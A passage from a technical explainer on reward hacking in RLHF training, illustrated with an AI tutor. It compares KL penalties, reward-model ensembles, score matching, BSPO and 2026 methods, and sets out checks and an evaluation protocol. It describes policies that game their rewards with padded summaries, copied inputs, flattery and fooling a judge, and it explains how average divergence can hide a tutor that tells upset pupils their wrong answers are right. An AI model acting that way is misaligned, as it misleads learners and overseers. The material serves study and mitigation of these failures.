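| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, no KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

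Removing the penalty from PPO tripled the gain in sentiment and raised perplexity by about 8 points. Ramamurthy and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the two averages aren't enough to prove it, because an enthusiastic review is less predictable than a lukewarm one even when a person wrote it. The penalty clearly limited both the sentiment gain and the change in wording.

Rita and colleagues later repeated the task with a Llama 2 model about sixty times as large. The right weight was hard to guess, and they could find it only through a series of full training runs. A weight of 0.1 gave the best results according to a language-model judge, with scores of 0.94 for success at writing a positive review and 0.73 for naturalness. A weight of 0.3 brought the distribution of rewards closest to that of human reviews.

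Some developers have since dropped the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples, and warns that dropping the penalty when a reward model or a language-model judge scores the answers risks reward hacking. Dialogue nearly always needs one of these riskier rewards.

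### Why a weak reference model leads to copying

A penalty can also cause bad behaviour if the reference model is bad at the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues used T5 without fine-tuning as the reference model for two tasks, writing a sentence from a list of words and describing the highlighted cells of a table. The penalty then led the policies to copy their input.

The formula for the best policy suggests why. Say the reference model copies the list of words with a probability of 0.2 and writes a given good sentence with a probability of 0.0001. Copying still scores perhaps 0.5 on word overlap, because the human sentence contains the same words, while the good sentence scores 0.9. With β at 0.1, this difference in score multiplies the good sentence's odds relative to copying by e^4, or about 55. But the sentence started 2,000 times less likely, so the best policy still copies about 37 times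 as often as it writes that sentence. A β below about 0.05 would make the good sentence more likely than copying, but it would also weaken the protection against other kinds of drift.

A better reference model solves the problem without weakening the penalty. If supervised fine-tuning has raised the good sentence to 0.2 and lowered copying to 0.01, the same reward makes the good sentence over a thousand times as likely as copying. Ramamurthy and colleagues call a supervised reference model critical for such tasks. If a tutor were trained with a raw reference model, the penalty would pull the policy towards whatever that model does with a lesson transcript, which may include writing the pupil's lines.

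Developers can also replace the reference model during training with a copy of the current policy, which is called a reference reset. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. If the first round ends at ρ × e^(r/β) and the second starts from there, the second ends at ρ × e^(2r/β), so k rounds are equivalent to a single round with a penalty weight of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets improved results on a summarisation task and led to policies whose output the reward model scored more accurately. Real training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum, so the path it takes can affect the result. In dialogue, however, resets risk making any drift from the first round part of the new reference model, and the penalty then discourages later training from correcting it.

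### What the average divergence hides

Suppose a tutor starts to tell pupils who sound upset that their wrong answer is right. Such pupils appear in 1 per cent of conversations, and in those the reply's probability rises from 1 to 50 per cent. The divergence in each of these conversations is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats

That averages about 0.016 nats over all conversations. The average would be the same if the policy had raised the probability of one harmless word from 50 to 59 per cent in every conversation.

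The penalty still applies in full to the upset pupils' conversations, but a score advantage of β × ln 99 is enough to overcome it. With β at 0.05, that advantage is 0.23, and a thumbs-up can easily add that much to the score. A developer who watches only the average divergence would see nothing unusual, so the penalty needs to be combined with methods that examine the reward and checks on the replies.

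### Combining several reward models

One way to make a learned reward safer is to train several reward models and distrust replies on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining their scores R₁ to R_k:

mean = (1/k) Σ R_i

worst case = the lowest R_i

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance of the R_i

The table applies them to invented scores from three reward models, with λ at 0.5.

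| Reply | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about twelfths | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Ten paragraphs on fractions | 3.0, 1.5, −0.6 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The mean favours the ten paragraphs because one model scores them far too high, while the other two rules favour the question. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves each model's zero point arbitrary, so the scores must be put on a common scale before their minimum or variance is meaningful.

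The experiment used five reward models with 44 million parameters each, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human labellers. When the program chose the best of up to 12,500 replies, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised in the runs with reversed preferences. In PPO training, both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

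That is a gain because a lighter penalty leaves the policy more freedom to improve. But it depends on the reward models making different mistakes, and these five learnt from the same comparisons, differing only in their random starting values and data order. If the teachers who supplied the comparisons overrated long replies, all five models would probably overrate them too, and no rule for combining the scores would reveal it. A fixed formula such as BERTScore has no random starting values to vary, so a developer who uses it can only combine it with other scores.

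*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also criticises the rules, because researchers usually present them as rules of thumb, with little guidance on which to prefer or how to set a constant such as λ. The paper proposes having the reward model predict a probability distribution over scores, then using a formula to calculate the training reward from that distribution.

### Matching the score of human replies

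Training could also stop asking for the highest possible score. Rita and colleagues reward the policy for scoring as much as a human reply to the same prompt:

reward(x, y) = −[ R(x, y) − R(x, human reply) ]²

If the reward model gives the teacher's reply 0.7, a tutor's reply that also scores 0.7 earns the maximum reward, 0. Replies that score 0.5 and 0.9 both earn −0.04. Training therefore doesn't push the tutor toward replies that the reward model overrates, and the tutor's wording can differ from the teacher's. These targets come straight from the data, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues measured their turning points with preliminary runs.

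On film reviews, the method matched supervised fine-tuning for naturalness and was better at writing positive reviews, without a search for a KL weight. Its results on summaries of Reddit posts show what it controls. The judge gives wordier summaries a higher verbosity score.

| Summaries | Reward model's score | Length in tokens | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.14 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Supervised | 0.03 | 44 | 0.74 |
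| PPO, tuned KL weight | 3.92 | 136 | 0.89 |
| Score matching | 4.17 | 138 | 0.87 |
| Score and length matching | 4.23 | 39 | 0.40 |

When Rita and colleagues rewarded the policy only for matching the human score, its summaries were more than three times as long as the human ones, because it could reach that score in a different way. Once they also rewarded it for matching the human length, its summaries matched the human ones in length and verbosity. PPO with a hand-tuned length penalty came equally close to the human summaries on the judge's measures taken together, so the main advantage of matching was that it needed no tuning.

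The method would not help a tutor whose only reward was BERTScore. The teacher's reply scores 1, the maximum, when compared with itself, so matching that score would again mean maximising similarity. A developer would need a second reply to the same message, or a reward that doesn't depend on the reference reply. The method also aims for the human level, which is a poor target if the human replies are mediocre. In the 2023 contest on teachers' replies, raters preferred prompted assistants to the real teachers.

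### Keeping to replies the reward model knows

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which guards only indirectly against replies unlike any the reward model was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which penalises these unfamiliar replies and lets the policy move freely among familiar ones. BSPO adds three steps to PPO.

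1. The reward model learns two jobs at once. It scores whole replies, and it also predicts how likely each next token was in the replies on which it trained. Call this probability q.
2. For each token the policy writes, the program checks q. A token with a q of zero is unsupported, meaning the training replies contained nothing like it in that position. (A network's probabilities never reach exactly zero, so in practice very small values have to count as zero.)
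3. The program computes the value network's targets as usual for supported tokens. After an unsupported token, it sets the target to correspond to the lowest possible return:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × expected Q at the next token, if q(a | s) > 0

Q(s, a) = Q_min, otherwise

PPO then calculates advantages from these values. Suppose the policy starts a reply with "twelfths twelfths", which no rated reply did. The second word gets a very low value even if the reward model scores the finished text highly, so training makes it less likely. A policy that writes only supported tokens gets the same values as in ordinary PPO, whereas a KL penalty also discourages familiar, useful replies that the reference model rarely wrote.

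There is fairly good evidence that scores are less reliable when replies contain unsupported tokens. The researchers collected replies from throughout training and checked how often the reward model agreed with a larger gold model about which of two replies was better. The models agreed 75.9 per cent of the time when the replies contained only supported tokens, and 58.1 per cent of the time when they didn't, which is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

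They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes. BSPO's gold score kept rising in all three experiments and finished highest, while most of the alternatives overoptimised, including a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. The ensembles' failure fits the earlier finding that they also need a small KL penalty. Constrained PPO, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Holding the proxy score steady evidently doesn't stop the quality of a policy's replies from shifting.

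BSPO assumes that the reward model is right about familiar replies. If the rated replies included plenty of flattery and the raters liked it, every flattering token would be supported. The test also checks tokens rather than facts, so "five sevenths" would pass if teachers had mentioned sevenths in a similar place. Even a good hint would fail if no teacher had tried it.

### How the methods compare in 2026

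Each of these papers found its own method best, so comparisons by other researchers are valuable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest. It tested BSPO, uncertainty-weighted ensembles, a related method called AdvPO, and plain Dr. GRPO on summaries and single instructions, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with a gold model as the judge. None of the earlier methods won overall, and the paper's own new method, SignCert-PO, had the highest win rate in most settings.

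SignCert-PO starts from the fact that the sign of a reply's advantage decides whether training makes the reply more or less likely. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features h, which represents the reply, by a list of weights w. With a group of replies to one prompt, the advantage of reply j is w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average. If the weights are wrong by a distance of up to ε, the advantage can change by at most ε times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest error that could reverse its sign is therefore

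Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

and training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Take two tutoring replies that both have an advantage of 0.3. One has features at a distance of 2 from the group's average and the other at a distance of 5, so Δ is 0.15 and 0.06. With ε at 0.05, their advantages shrink to 0.20 and 0.05. The more unusual reply has much less influence, because a small error in the reward model could have produced its advantage. If Δ is smaller than ε, the factor is negative and the update goes the other way.

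The method needs only one reward model and none of its training data, which suits developers who use a reward model that somebody else trained. Its weakness is that it doesn't catch errors the reward model makes with high confidence. For example, if the reward model consistently overrates bland encouragement by a wide margin, the encouragement will get a large Δ, and training will treat the advantage as reliable.

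Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularisation has a similar limit. They argue that reward hacking often takes a policy to a sharp peak, where a slight change to the reply would lose much of the reward, and they steer it towards flatter ground by maximising

J(π) − γ × ‖∇J(π)‖²

Here γ is the strength of the regularisation, not a discount factor. The program estimates the effect of the second term by moving the parameters slightly along the gradient and computing the gradient again. In experiments that included summaries and mathematics, this method did better than a KL penalty, and it stopped a small Qwen model from fooling the language model that marked its answers. But the supporting theory assumes continuous actions instead of tokens, and Ackermann and colleagues say they haven't shown whether the method avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong. Bland encouragement is probably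 such a region for BERTScore, since most small changes in wording would leave its similarity to the teachers' replies about the same.

The two 2026 papers share several researchers, and neither tested conversations. For a tutor trained on a learned reward, the evidence supports starting from a supervised reference model with a moderate KL penalty and adding an ensemble or one of the newer methods if the checks still show overoptimisation. For a tutor trained on BERTScore, most of these methods are irrelevant because they address a learned reward model's uncertainty, and BERTScore is a formula with no such uncertainty.

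### Checks outside the reward

The simplest check is to track scores that training doesn't maximise. Such a score helps only if it fails in different ways from the reward. METEOR is a weak check on a policy trained on ROUGE because the two fail in similar ways. The DialogRPT score that favoured "Hello" is a weak check on any policy. Developers can test a metric beforehand by using it to score obviously bad replies.

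Simple counts often detect more than complex metrics. Counting how often the tutor speaks in the pupil's role would have exposed the worst fault in Huber and colleagues' teaching models, which barely affected their metrics. Average length would have exposed Rita and colleagues' long summaries, whose reward looked the same as that of human summaries. Measuring variety requires two counts. The share of distinct words within a reply detects repetition like "hunting hunting", and the number of distinct replies across different messages detects a stock answer, such as the translation model's sentence about a hotel. Longer texts repeat more words, so the first count should use passages of equal length.

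Human ratings remain the best evidence about quality. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that these ratings usually agreed with automatic metrics. The main exception, already seen on DailyDialog, was PPO after supervised training. Adding PPO also improved the metric scores but not the human ratings on writing sentences from a list of words, a task the researchers considered easy to hack.

They concluded that automatic metrics usually agree with people once the text is natural enough. This suggests first making sure that the replies are natural, then using metrics to compare versions, and asking people before choosing between versions that the metrics separate only slightly. Someone should also read the replies, because a reader will quickly notice problems such as a tutor answering its own questions, which metrics miss unless somebody has thought to measure them.

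### Criteria for judging a tutor

General quality ratings can still miss whether a tutor teaches. Kochmar and colleagues therefore built their 2025 contest around four questions about a reply to a pupil's mistake in mathematics:

- Does it recognise that there is a mistake?
- Does it point to where the mistake is?
- Does it offer useful guidance without revealing the answer?
- Is it clear what the pupil should do next?

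Annotators answered each question with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The reply "The answer is 5/6" does badly on guidance, while "Nearly!" indicates the mistake but does little else. Annotators can judge both without a reference reply. On replies that several annotators labelled, Fleiss' kappa was about 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was far better than on small talk in Ramamurthy and colleagues' experiment, although the two used different measures.

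More than 50 teams then built programs to predict the annotators' labels. The main measure was macro F1, which gives each of the three labels equal weight, so a program can't do well by always answering "yes". The best scores were 0.718 for recognising a mistake, 0.598 for locating it and 0.583 for guidance. On a separate task, the best program identified which of nine tutors had written a reply with an F1 of 0.970. Programs can recognise a tutor's style far more reliably than they can judge its guidance, so a policy rewarded by such a program might learn to sound like a good tutor without learning to teach like one.

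*GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports 120 experiments with five open models as judges on the same four questions. The best judge scored 0.77 for recognising a mistake. For locating mistakes and for guidance, the best published results it lists are 0.68 and 0.67, both from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores come from the contest's development data, so they don't show a definite improvement on the 2025 results. Judges can also be fragile. One fine-tuned model's score fell from 0.72 to 0.22 when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode, because it began to solve the pupil's problem instead of labelling the tutor's reply.

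Judges of this quality are more useful for following averages than for marking single replies. If a developer knows how often the judge says "yes" to good replies and to bad ones, the true share of good replies is

true share = (share the judge accepts − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

For example, a judge might accept 80 per cent of replies with good guidance and 30 per cent of replies without it. If it accepts 55 per cent of a tutor's replies before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the true share of replies with good guidance has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. The calculation fails if training has changed the judge's error rates. This may well happen when the policy learns wording that the judge overrates. People therefore need to label a new sample after training, and the judge that checks the policy should not also supply its reward.

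### A protocol for the teacher-reply task

Huber and colleagues trained models to write a teacher's next message, using BERTScore as the reward, but their results couldn't show whether the reward helped or whether it caused the models' strange replies. Repeating the experiment could answer both questions. The limits suggested here are illustrative.

The comparison needs three versions of one model: one untrained, one trained with supervision on the lessons, and one trained with rewards starting from the supervised version. The supervised version also serves as the reference model. All three should use the same length limits and method of picking tokens, and each kind of training should be run several times, so that differences in settings can't explain the results.

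Before training, the developer scores test replies with BERTScore F1. The replies should include a good reply worded differently from the teacher's, the teacher's reply with its key word changed, a bland encouragement, and a good reply wrongly labelled "student:". If any of the last three scores higher than the first, the reward needs fixing before training starts. For example, the developer could subtract a fixed amount from the score of any reply with the wrong label.

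The developer then uses the scores to set the KL weight. The supervised model writes eight replies to each of a few hundred messages, and the developer measures how far the best reply typically scores above the average one. If the difference is 0.05, a weight of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the better reply over the average one by 2.7. That is a cautious starting weight, and the developer should lower it only while the replies continue to pass the checks.

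At regular points in training, the policy answers the same 1,000 messages from lessons it hasn't seen.

| Check | Measure | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Replies that contain a student's line or only a label | More than the supervised model |
| Length | Average and spread, in tokens | Average 20 per cent from the teachers' |
| Variety | Distinct words per passage, distinct replies overall | A steady fall |
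| Outside score | A judge using the teaching criteria | A fall while BERTScore rises |
| Divergence | Average, and the highest 5 per cent of conversations | A sharp rise in the highest 5 per cent |

Someone also reads 150 replies each time: 50 chosen at random, the 50 with the highest BERTScore, and 50 from the conversations with the highest divergence. The random sample alone would usually miss rare faults. If a bad reply appears half the time in 1 per cent of conversations, it makes up 0.5 per cent of all replies, and a random sample of 50 will contain no example 78 per cent of the time. Sorting by divergence makes such conversations easier to find, at least while the rest of the policy has moved little. Reading the replies with the highest BERTScores helps to find wording that the reward overrates.

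Teachers then compare the supervised and reward-trained replies to 200 messages without knowing which is which. They judge whether each reply responds to the student, gives guidance without doing the task, and makes the next step clear. The questions about mistakes apply only where the student has made one, which happens less often in these English lessons than in the mathematics dialogues of the 2025 contest. With 200 independent choices, a preference below about 57 per cent could easily be due to chance. If teachers prefer the supervised replies, even a large rise in BERTScore was not an improvement.

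The developer will probably choose the final version from several saved during training, and the one that looks best will do so partly by luck. The last comparison should therefore use new messages and, if possible, new teachers.
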